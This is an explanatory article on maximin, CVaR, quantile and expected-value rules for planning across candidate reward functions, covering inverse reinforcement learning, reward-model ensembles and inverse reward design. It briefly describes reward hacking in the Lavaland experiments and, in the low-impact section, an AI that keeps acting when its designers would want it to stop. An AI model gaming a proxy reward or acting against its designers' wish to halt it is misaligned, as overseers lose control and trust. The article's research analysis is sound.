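# Maximin, CVaR and quantile rules for planning across candidate reward functions

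## Planning when the reward function is uncertain

Planning under reward uncertainty means choosing a course of action when several different accounts of what people want all fit the evidence. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent looks for behaviour that collects as much numerical reward as possible. Textbook problems specify the reward, but in practice somebody has to write it down or infer it from what people do and say, and the inference often leaves the agent with several candidate reward functions. A plan that does well under one candidate can do terribly under another.

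A robot that is uncertain about its reward function can judge a plan in at least four ways: by the plan's average result across the candidate functions, its worst result, a low quantile of its results, or the average of the worst fraction of its results. The last measure comes from finance and is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The four rules can lead the same robot to choose different plans from the same evidence.

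### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It has states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. It also has a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state, or to each action in each state. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every state, possibly with some randomness, and "plan" here means a policy. The *return* of a plan is its expected total reward. Most treatments include a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

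Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write the return as a product:

ρ(π, r) = u_π · r

Here u_π lists how much (discounted) time the policy π spends on each action in each state, and r lists the reward for each of those state-action pairs. The policy and the environment together determine u_π, and the reward function enters only through r. So an agent that knows its environment can compute u_π once, without knowing the reward function, and then use it to score the policy under any number of reward functions.

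### Why the evidence leaves several candidates standing

An agent can learn about the reward from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, or from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two attempts. A designer can also write a reward function by hand, but all three methods leave some uncertainty about the reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward from demonstrations. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward fits whatever the expert did, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used the term "degeneracy" for the general problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

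Many of the candidate reward functions that fit an expert's behaviour are plausible. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir describe a problem with four states in which the expert keeps returning to one of them, s1. From s1, the expert's preferred action leads to s1, s2 or s3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expert may value s1 itself, or may value s2 or s3 and return to s1 only because it leads there, and the behaviour would look the same in each case.

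More demonstrations remove only part of the uncertainty about the reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish uncertainty from a small sample, which more data would reduce, from underspecification, which remains however many demonstrations are added. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Their solution for one class of problems requires demonstrations for the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

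Comparisons between attempts also constrain the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe each piece of feedback by its *feasible set*, the set of reward functions that could have produced it. If a person judges attempt 1 no better than attempt 2, the feasible set contains every reward function that gives attempt 1 a return no higher than attempt 2's. A second judgement narrows the candidates to the reward functions in both feasible sets. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that even a flawless judge would reveal only the order of the attempts, so doubling every reward would fit the judgements equally well.

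A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. If the judge errs more often when two attempts are close in value, the error rate indicates the size of the gap. This requires infinite data and errors that follow the assumed pattern exactly, and real people's errors probably won't.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers tasks of variable length, such as those that end on success or failure. In these tasks, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change how an agent behaves. An extra point per step may lead it to prolong the task, while losing a point per step may lead it to finish sooner. But when a person compares two clips of equal length, the constant changes both sums by the same amount, so the standard model of preferences predicts the same answers with or without the constant.

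Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that even a hand-written reward is only one more piece of evidence about what its designer wants. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward that sends a robot to a target and favours dirt paths over grass. Her test terrain contains no lava, and she does not think about lava. On that terrain, a reward that ignores lava and one that punishes it severely would have produced the same behaviour, so the fact that she wrote the first is very weak evidence against the second.

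This ambiguity is harmless when the same plan is optimal under every reward function that fits the evidence, because the agent can adopt that plan without learning which reward function is correct. Skalse and colleagues find that this is often the case when the agent plans in the same environment the evidence came from, although evidence from error-free comparisons is an exception.

Reward functions that demonstrations cannot distinguish in one environment can have very different expected rewards in another. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal odds. Rewards of 1 and 1 average to 1, and so do rewards of 101 and −99, so an expert's behaviour cannot separate the two pairs. If the odds in a new environment are 90 to 10, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages 81. At 10 to 90, the second averages −79. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that where the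 odds differ between the two environments, demonstrations do not constrain the expected reward at all. Their result requires reward functions that depend on where the agent lands, as these do, and it weakens if one can rule those out.

### Where hypothesis sets come from

Each candidate reward function is a *reward hypothesis*, and the candidates an agent considers form its *hypothesis set*. If the hypotheses have probabilities that account for the evidence, those probabilities form the *posterior*. Agents usually get their hypothesis sets from one of three sources.

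**Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).** Ramachandran and Amir start with prior probabilities over reward functions and assume that the expert is good but fallible. The expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α is the confidence placed in the expert. They use Bayes' theorem to get the posterior and sample from it with a random walk through the space of reward functions. Each of the N samples counts as a candidate reward function with probability 1/N. Such samplers have struggled beyond small problems. Bajgar and colleagues replace the random walk with a faster approximation and report the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels.

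Inverse reward design treats the reward that the designer wrote as evidence about the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it would have led to behaviour in the training environment that scores well on the true reward. Applying Bayes' rule to this assumption gives a posterior in which both the reward that penalises lava and the one that leaves it out remain plausible.

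**Reward-model ensembles.** A reward model is a network that learns from human judgements to score a language model's answers, and an ensemble is several of these trained separately. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. On familiar data, the models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy on a summarisation task was 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But two models with different pretraining seeds, each picking the best of sixteen outputs, disagreed more than half the time. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) found that ten identically configured models gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman.

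An ensemble does not provide a posterior over its members. Giving five networks a weight of 20 per cent each is a choice that nothing in their training supports. Lazzati and Metelli's feasible set has no probabilities either, which they give as their reason for planning against the worst case. Of the four rules, only maximin, which means planning for the worst hypothesis, needs no probabilities.

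All four can guard only against hypotheses in the set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their method cannot work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If no hypothesis in the set treats crossing the ground as a disaster, being cautious about the others will not protect against that possibility.

### Return vectors and a running example

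A plan's *return vector* lists its return under each of N hypotheses about the reward function, R1 to RN. A *decision rule* uses these vectors to choose a plan.

If one plan returns more than another under every hypothesis, the robot can discard the weaker plan without assigning probabilities to the hypotheses or deciding how cautious to be. The rules can disagree when one plan returns more under some hypotheses and less under others.

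Lazzati and Metelli observe that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and plan as though it were the true reward. This is also a decision rule, but it uses only one entry of the vector and gives no estimate of how much the agent could lose if the choice was wrong.

Suppose a robot has an errand to run. It can wait where it is (plan A), take a detour (plan B) or take a shortcut over unfamiliar ground (plan C). What it has learned so far does not show how people feel about a robot crossing that ground, so it has three hypotheses: crossing is harmless (H1), mildly bad (H2) or ruinous (H3).

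| Plan | H1: harmless (probability 0.80) | H2: mildly bad (0.15) | H3: ruinous (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: detour | 6 | 5 | −2 |
| C: shortcut | 10 | 2 | −20 |

Each row is a return vector. Plan C is the best of the three if the ground is harmless and much the worst if crossing it is ruinous. Plan B gives up a few points under H1 and in exchange loses only a little under H3. (One can picture the detour as clipping the edge of the same ground.) No plan beats another in every column, so the robot needs a rule:

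- The *expected-value rule* takes the plan with the highest probability-weighted average return, and picks C.
- *Maximin* takes the plan whose lowest return is highest, and picks A.
- *CVaR* with a *tail fraction* q of 0.20 takes the plan with the highest average return over the worst 20 per cent of the probability, and picks B.

The *quantile objective*, also called value at risk (VaR), ranks plans by a fixed low quantile of their return under the posterior over reward functions. The top-ranked plan here depends on the quantile used.

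Any of these answers could be reasonable, depending on the robot. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that detects an unknown object in the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes. The vacuum cleaner risks much less by carrying on, and it would be of little use if it refused to clean any floor it had not seen before.

The probabilities in the table may also be unreliable. Suppose all the robot's evidence comes from places without this kind of ground, as Alice's came from places without lava, and all three hypotheses explain it equally well. Then, by Bayes' theorem, their relative probabilities are the same as in the prior. The 0.05 on H3 would be an assumption someone made before the first demonstration, and any rule that uses the number would depend on that assumption.

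### Uncertainty about the reward and chance in the outcome

The 5 per cent in the last column is the probability that a candidate reward function is correct, not the chance of an accident. Each entry in the table already averages over the possible outcomes of a plan. Suppose that under H1 the shortcut goes smoothly nine times in ten, for 12 points, and badly one time in ten, for −8. Its expected return is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−8) = 10, which is the entry for C. The robot would still face that risk of a bad crossing if it knew for certain that H1 was true. It could also know precisely how every crossing will go and still have no idea whether people mind.

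Over a thousand crossings under H1, good and bad luck roughly cancel, and the robot averages about 10 points a trip. But if H3 is true, the expected loss is 20 points on every trip, however many trips the robot makes. Asking the people it works for another question may shift probability from one hypothesis to another, but their answer won't make the ground less slippery.

Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which reward is right, and aleatoric risk is chance in the outcome. The two are easy to confuse because researchers apply the same measures, including CVaR, to both. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, note that most earlier work on cautious reinforcement learning assumed a known reward and guarded against uncertain or random dynamics. Brown and colleagues say much the same of methods that imitate a risk-averse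 expert, and see no obvious way to adapt those methods to doubt about the reward. The four rules here deal with doubt about the reward. They operate across the columns of the table, where each entry is already an average over chance outcomes.

Comparing returns across the columns assumes that a return of 0 marks the same level under H1, H2 and H3, and that one point is worth the same in each. The evidence does not guarantee this. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that, in the standard model of preference comparisons, a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a given prompt and fit the data exactly as well. If the members of an ensemble have different constants, the lowest score among them is meaningless. The assumption is kept for now and will be questioned after the strongest case for each rule has been presented.

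## Averaging over the reward hypotheses

For the robot with an errand, the expected-value rule gives the shortcut (plan C) an average return of 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × (−20) = 7.3. The detour (plan B) averages 0.80 × 6 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × (−2) = 5.45, and waiting (plan A) averages 0. So the robot takes the shortcut, even though it assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that crossing is ruinous.

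That may look reckless. The case for it begins with some convenient algebra.

### Planning with the mean reward

The time a plan spends on each action in each state, u_π, does not depend on which reward function is correct, so it factors out of the average:

average return of π = p₁(u_π · R₁) + p₂(u_π · R₂) + … + p_N(u_π · R_N)

= u_π · (p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + p_N R_N) = u_π · R̄

The plan with the highest average return is the best plan for the mean reward function R̄. Ramachandran and Amir prove this for Bayesian IRL. They also use the fact that the best achievable return under each hypothesis does not depend on the plan the agent chooses, so the plan that maximises the average return also minimises the expected shortfall from the best achievable return.

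An agent with a thousand posterior samples of the reward function can average them and solve a single planning problem with any standard algorithm. An agent using maximin can't take this shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that when an agent scores a whole trajectory by the worst of its sampled rewards, the score may not break down into a reward for each state, in which case the task is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process.

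Planning for the mean differs from planning for the most likely hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and three plans have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7) under them. The third plan has the highest average return, though it is best under neither hypothesis.

Where no such compromise exists, an averaging agent commits fully to one option. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One reward function rewards every turn spent in the left-hand square, and another rewards every turn spent in the right-hand one. If the squares are equally far away, an averaging robot goes to the likelier one and stays there. This resembles Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once somebody optimises it. Armstrong argues that the behaviour is optimal given the robot's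 beliefs, and that people fear it because they know something about the rewards that they have left out. They may know, for instance, that returns diminish. If the hundredth turn in a square is worth much less than the first, averaging will itself favour dividing the time between the squares.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* uses the same construction for an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right. The agent takes a weighted sum of the theories' reward functions. The paper restricts this method to theories that share a common scale. The restriction matters for any set of hypotheses, because multiplying one hypothesis's rewards by ten changes the mean and can change the plan. Adding a constant to every plan's return under one hypothesis doesn't affect the choice of plan, because it shifts every average by the same amount.

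### The argument from consistent choice

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between gambles with known probabilities satisfy a few axioms, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage's 1954 version derives the probabilities from the person's choices too, instead of assuming they are known. His setup can be written as a table with acts as rows and states of the world as columns. A column can also stand for a hypothesis about what people want, so the robot's table already has the right form.

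*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) sets out Savage's main postulates. One requires a complete and consistent ranking of acts, and another rejects any act that is dominated by an alternative. Maximin, CVaR and the quantile objective violate a different postulate, the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same payoff in some column of the payoff table, the size of that payoff must not affect the choice between them.

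To see the violation, suppose the shortcut and the detour had the same return, x, under H3, giving them return vectors of (10, 2, x) and (6, 5, x). The shortcut's average would be 2.75 higher whatever x was. With x = −20, maximin ranks the two plans equal, because both have a worst return of −20. With x = 20, the worst returns are 2 and 5, and maximin ranks the detour higher. CVaR with q = 0.20 ranks the detour higher in both cases. But if the shortcut's return under H1 is 20 instead of 10, CVaR ranks the detour higher at x = −20 (−1.25 against −3.5) and the shortcut higher at x = 20 (6.5 against 5.25).

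It is hard to see why x should affect the robot's choice while the robot is unsure whether H3 is true. If it learned that H3 was false, x would be irrelevant, and if it learned that H3 was true, the two plans would be equally good, so x gives it no reason to switch in either case. This reasoning is an instance of the sure-thing principle. Savage wrote that, except possibly for the ranking postulate, he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance". Ellsberg observes that minimising the largest regret (the gap between a plan's return and the best available under the same hypothesis) respects the sure-thing principle but violates the ranking postulate.

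These theorems concern utility, a narrower notion than return. They support averaging the robot's returns only if the returns already measure how much better one result is than another, including any dislike of bad results.

### Ruin as a number in the table

Defenders of averaging use this condition to answer the charge that the rule is reckless. An entry of −20 means that ruin under H3 is exactly twice as bad as a good crossing under H1 is good. They argue that anyone who finds this absurdly mild should change the entry rather than the rule. With y in place of −20, the shortcut averages 8.3 + 0.05y, so the detour beats it once y falls below −57, and even waiting beats it once y falls below −166. A designer who sets a low entry because ruin is so bad, and then plans for the worst hypothesis for the same reason, counts the badness of ruin twice.

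I think this reply is sound but incomplete, because somebody still has to choose between −20 and −57. The evidence used to produce the hypotheses often doesn't determine their units, and then the quality of the average depends on the convention used to set them.

### What happens to the spread

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that planning for the average discards the uncertainty captured by the inference. A plan that returned 7.3 under every hypothesis would tie with the shortcut, whose returns range from 10 down to −20. If the returns are utilities, a defender of averaging can accept the tie, because the shortcut's average already includes the −20.

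The uncertainty matters again once the robot can ask a question. If someone could tell it for certain which hypothesis is true, it would take the shortcut under H1, the detour under H2 and wait under H3, for an average of 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 0 = 8.75. An averaging robot would give up as much as 1.45 points for that answer. The problem no longer collapses to a mean reward, because the robot's behaviour depends on which hypothesis is true and u_π no longer factors out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key. They also concede that their cautious planner avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, along with the lava.

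A robot with nobody to ask gets no benefit from this, and for it the defence rests entirely on the returns being utilities.

### The optimiser's curse

A planner that compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest estimate will tend to keep one whose estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect. Its simplest example, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), has three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is correct on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a person who always picks that option will be disappointed by that much on average. With ten options the figure is 1.54.

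The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's. Since the best option's overestimate averages zero, the chosen option's averages zero or more.

The effect weakens when the options' true values lie far apart, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to some of their figures did not change this pattern. It also weakens when the errors are positively correlated. Plans scored by the same mean reward function will share many errors, because most routes cross the same familiar ground. A shortcut over new ground has an error that the other plans don't share, so it is the kind of plan that can be chosen because its value is overestimated.

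Smith and Winkler keep the expected-value rule but change the estimates. They treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which pulls it towards what is typical (*shrinkage*). Suppose the values of such plans average about 0, with a standard deviation of 5, and all the distributions are normal. If the shortcut's estimate of 7.3 has a standard error of 5, because nobody has seen the ground, it shrinks to 3.65. If the detour's estimate of 5.45 has a standard error of only 2, it shrinks to 4.70. The robot now takes the detour because it has the higher expected value.

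If a Bayesian IRL agent has a correct prior and an accurate posterior, choosing plans by such posterior means removes the expected disappointment. A posterior mean is already the expected true value given the data, and using the same data to pick a plan does not change that. The plain average of five reward models is more exposed to disappointment because no prior has shrunk it.

Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions come from. One answer is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from a whole group of options. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later used it. But *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. In the robot's case, for example, if the shortcut's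 error had been 3 instead of 5, its estimate would have shrunk only to 5.37, and the shortcut would have won. A long record of similar plans could settle which error is right, but no such record exists for ground the robot has never crossed.

Ben-Haim avoids the distributions by setting a lowest acceptable value, the requirement, and picking the plan that can absorb the largest error before falling below it. With the errors of 5 and 2 as units and a requirement of 2 points, the shortcut can absorb (7.3 − 2)/5 = 1.06 units and the detour (5.45 − 2)/2 = 1.73, so the method picks the detour. With a requirement of 5 points it picks the shortcut, so the planner has to choose a requirement instead of a prior.

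### When the tail probability is wrong

The 0.05 probability assigned to H3 may be wrong too. If probability moves from H1 to H3, the shortcut keeps the higher average until H3 reaches about 0.13, so doubling the original figure would not change the robot's choice. But if ruin counted as −200, the choice would change at about 0.015. Entering a worse number for ruin, as the defender recommends, makes the choice depend on smaller probabilities, which are harder to estimate.

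A defender of averaging would again answer with better inference, this time using a wider prior that gives more weight to unfamiliar and unpleasant reward functions. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* shows how an agent can account for a general suspicion of its stated reward. The agent may know only that this reward is a proxy, and that pursuing it to the limit does worse by the true reward than some default policy. It can then rule out candidate true rewards that conflict with this knowledge and average over the rest.

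This helps a designer who knows roughly how proxies fail. It helps much less with setting the 0.05 if that number comes straight from the prior. Unlike maximin, averaging requires the number to be about right, and the designer can't ensure that by analysing the existing data more carefully.

### Ellsberg's urns

Some theorists think a probability that nobody can trust is different in kind from an ordinary one. Ellsberg imagines an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. When people can bet on red or on black to win $100, they very often choose red. When they can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", the same people often choose "black or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because if red is more likely than black, "red or yellow" must also be more likely than "black or yellow". The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since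 the two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays.

Many people stood by their choices after Ellsberg pointed out the conflict, and he reports that Savage was among them. Ellsberg called the missing factor *ambiguity*. It depends on how much information a person has, how reliable it is and how consistent it is, and it affects their confidence in a probability without changing the probability. The robot's 0.05 is ambiguous if it comes from a designer's guess, but would be much less so if it came from thousands of relevant judgements.

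Ellsberg's evidence was informal, and he was more interested in predicting considered choices than in prescribing them. Some of the economists he asked, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. A defender of averaging can treat the common pattern as a mistake, although one that people are unusually reluctant to correct.

Maximin over the payoffs does not explain the pattern either, because all four bets can pay nothing. The pattern does fit a rule of judging each bet by its lowest expected value across all possible mixes of balls. Red is then worth a third of the prize and black nothing, while "black or yellow" is worth two thirds and "red or yellow" only one third.

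## Planning for the worst hypothesis

One form of maximin ranks bets by their lowest expected value across every possible mix of balls. The simplest form ranks plans only by the lowest entry in their return vectors. For the robot with an errand, those entries are 0 for waiting (plan A), −2 for the detour (plan B) and −20 for the shortcut (plan C), so the robot waits.

A maximin agent would wait whatever probabilities it gave the three hypotheses, which makes the rule attractive when the 0.05 on H3 is only a designer's guess. Unlike averaging, maximin also guarantees that the plan's expected return will be no lower than its lowest entry, as long as the true reward function is in the hypothesis set.

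Staying put guarantees a return of only 0, but maximin doesn't always recommend doing nothing. If the robot could rule out H3, the lowest returns would be 0, 5 and 2, and it would take the detour, which guarantees 5. Maximin's choice therefore depends heavily on which hypotheses are in the set.

### Wald's rule and the 1989 theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1940s as a way to choose a statistical procedure when the true state of the world is unknown. He judged each procedure by its largest expected loss and picked the one for which that loss was smallest. He also described the problem as a game between the statistician and Nature. The usual objection is that the true state of the world isn't chosen to make the statistician lose.

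This objection is weaker when a planner uses a learned reward. A search through thousands of plans tends to select those whose value is overestimated (the optimiser's curse), so even without an adversary, the errors that affect the chosen plan are worse than typical errors.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a more general defence in 1989. Like Savage, they started from axioms about how a person ranks acts. They combined two distinctive axioms with the familiar requirements that the ranking be complete and consistent, and that an act at least as good as another in every column rank at least as high.

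*Certainty independence* requires the robot to keep its ranking of two plans when each is mixed with the same sure return. Suppose the robot ranks the detour above the shortcut. If a coin toss now decides whether it carries out its plan or gets 4 points under every hypothesis, it must still rank the detour higher. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom requires this for a mixture with any third option, including one whose return varies across the hypotheses. Gilboa and Schmeidler drop that stronger requirement because a varying option can offset the risk in one plan while adding to the risk in the other.

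*Uncertainty aversion* requires that if two plans are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Suppose one plan returns 10 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, and another plan returns 0 and 10. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected return of 5 under both hypotheses. This raises a maximin agent's worst-case expected return from 0 to 5, but it doesn't help an agent that averages over equally likely hypotheses, since each plan already averages 5.

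Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a ranking satisfies all their axioms exactly when it orders acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. This is weaker than a proof that agents should plan for the worst hypothesis, because the axioms leave the set open. In the robot's case, suppose H2 keeps its probability of 0.15 while H3's may vary:

- If the set contains only the original distribution, with 0.05 on H3, the robot takes the shortcut, which averages 7.3.
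- If H3's probability can be anything from 0.01 to 0.20, the lowest averages are 0 for waiting, 4.25 for the detour and 2.8 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the detour.
- If the set contains every distribution over the three hypotheses, including certainty in H3, the lowest averages are 0, −2 and −20, and the robot waits.

All three robots satisfy the axioms, so the theorem supports some caution when nobody can trust the probabilities, but extreme caution requires a separate argument for allowing H3 to be nearly certain. With H2 held at 0.15, waiting beats the detour only if the set includes distributions that give H3 a probability above about 0.73. It is hard to see why a designer who guessed 0.05 for H3 would include them.

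The theorem is also hard to use for building a robot, because it derives the set of distributions from a complete ranking of acts, whereas the builder needs the set in order to produce the ranking. And like Savage's theorem, it assumes that utilities in different columns share a scale.

### Playing against an adversary

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned the game against Nature into an algorithm. In apprenticeship learning, an agent learns a task by watching an expert. Syed and Schapire assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state. The agent doesn't know the weights, except that none is negative and they sum to 1. The planner picks a policy π, and an adversary picks the weights w that make the policy look as bad as possible next to the expert's:

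v* = max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E]

Here μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π, and μ_E is the same list for the expert. The planner may randomise by drawing one policy at the start and following it throughout. This is a two-player zero-sum game because one side's gain is the other's loss.

The planner can commit to a policy before the adversary chooses its weights and still be sure of matching the expert. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the value of such a game doesn't depend on who moves first. If the adversary had to announce its weights first, the planner would face an ordinary planning problem with a known reward, and the best policy for that reward does at least as well as the expert. So v* can't be negative.

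By the same theorem, a maximin plan is also one of the best plans for an agent that averages over the hypotheses using the most unfavourable prior. In the game with returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10), the planner guarantees an expected return of 5 by tossing a coin, and the adversary limits every plan to 5 by weighting the hypotheses equally. The coin toss is therefore among the best plans for an agent that uses those equal weights as its probabilities. For the robot with an errand, one such prior puts all the probability on H3.

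Armstrong's robot settles in the more likely of its two squares when it averages over the candidate rewards. Under maximin, if it starts midway between the squares, it divides its time between them, because either reward might be the true one.

Syed and Schapire solve the game in rounds, starting with equal weights on the features. Each round finds the best policy for the current weights, then lowers the weight of features on which that policy beat the expert and raises the weight of those on which it did worse. After enough rounds, a random draw from all the policies found is close to the maximin solution. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, k, whereas an earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng needed about k log k.

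If v* is positive, the agent beats the expert under every allowed set of weights. This is possible only because the weights can't be negative, so the agent knows which direction is good for each feature. A designer who doesn't know the right directions can add the negative of every feature to the list. But then any change from the expert's totals makes some feature or its negative worse, and the adversary can put all its weight there, so the agent can do no better than match the expert's totals exactly.

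The algorithm also works without an expert, by setting μ_E to zero. The result is then plain maximin over the features.

### Solving it as a linear program

The game has an enormous number of possible policies, so writing out its full table of payoffs is hopeless. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, avoid the table by choosing the time spent on each action in each state, the list written earlier as u_π. They call the k known reward functions *basis rewards*. An average of several numbers can't be lower than the lowest of them, so the adversary never needs to mix, and its best move is to put all the weight on one basis reward. The problem becomes:

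maximise B

subject to B ≤ u · R_i − V_i for every basis reward i,

where V_i is the expert's return under basis reward R_i. Further constraints make sure that u describes something an agent could really do. No entry may be negative, and the visits to each state must equal its chance of being the starting state plus the discounted arrivals from other states. The solver raises B until it meets the smallest of the k margins over the expert and can't increase that margin any further. Dividing the time spent on each action by the total time in that state gives the policy.

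The problem is linear in u and B, so standard software can solve it. In experiments, Syed and colleagues found this approach up to 100 times faster than the game-playing algorithm. It also returns a single policy, which may choose actions at random, instead of a lottery over many policies.

Three reward hypotheses give three constraints on B. With the V_i set to zero, the program finds the plan with the highest worst-case return. So maximin is not especially hard to compute in a small environment whose transitions are known. But the program needs a variable for every action in every state, which rules it out for very large problems.

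### Maximin for low-impact AI

Maximin can also limit what an AI does to the rest of the world. The designer fills the hypothesis set with utility functions covering many things that people might care about, and shifts each one so that shutting down immediately scores 0. The AI will then take another action only if that action's expected score is at least 0 under every utility function in the set.

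Planning for the worst hypothesis handles some ignorance about values very well, since the designer doesn't have to decide which function is right or how likely each one is. But a larger set of candidate functions leaves the AI with less to do. If the set contains a utility function and its exact negative, every change that raises one lowers the other, and no plan can guarantee more than shutting down does.

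A maximin agent can sometimes improve its guarantee by learning, even without a prior. Consider again two hypotheses and three plans with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7). Maximin picks the third plan. Now suppose that a signal identifies the true hypothesis correctly 80 per cent of the time. Choosing the best plan for the hypothesis the signal indicates returns 8 on average under either hypothesis, compared with 7 for the third plan. The agent needs to know how the signal behaves under each hypothesis, but not how likely the hypotheses are.

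The same approach fails for the robot with an errand. Suppose a bystander knows whether crossing is ruinous and gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time. The robot could wait if the answer is yes and take the detour if it is no. That policy returns 5.94 under H1 and 4.95 under H2. Under H3 it returns 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02, which is less than the 0 from waiting, so the robot waits. Waiting is the best plan under H3, so any policy that might depart from it scores lower there. Only a bystander who never says crossing is safe when it is ruinous could get this robot to move.

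One remedy is to add a small reward for a useful task. The AI maximises the lowest utility in the set plus ε times its task score, where ε is a small positive number. Since shutting down is always available, the AI will never accept a loss of more than ε times the improvement in its task score on any utility function. This gives the AI a reason to act. But if it finds out halfway through that it has the wrong task, some utilities may already have dropped below zero. Its best move may then be to keep acting to raise them, when its designers would want it to stop.

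### Inverse reward design and Lavaland

All of this assumes that somebody has supplied a sensible set. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the set from the reward function that the designer wrote, which they call the *proxy*. Their assumption that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training makes the probability of the proxy w̃, when the true weights are w, proportional to

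exp(β w · φ̃)

where φ̃ lists the features that a robot following the proxy would collect, on average, in the training environment. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Alice's training terrain has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero. Any weight w puts on lava is multiplied by zero, so her proxy gives no information about that weight. It could still be strongly positive or strongly negative.

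Calculating the full posterior also requires a normalising constant, which compares the proxy with every other reward the designer might have written, and each comparison requires solving another planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of alternative rewards. The other uses the constant from a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, and the robot then reasons as though it had watched β demonstrations of the proxy's behaviour on the training map.

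The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps had 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. One robot sampled reward functions from its posterior and planned for the worst of them, while another took the proxy reward literally. The researchers measured how often each robot entered a lava cell, as a share of runs.

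The test had four versions. In the first, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. The second modelled *reward hacking*, in which an agent finds a way to score highly without doing what the designer wanted. Two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but on the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target.

The other two versions were harder because the robot had no indicator for lava. For each cell, it received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the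 label.

The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. The version with the classifier was by far the hardest for both robots. The classifier forced every cell into a familiar category, so there was a fair chance that at least one lava cell would be classified as the target. It also made the inference harder, because the reward was no longer a linear function of what the robot observed.

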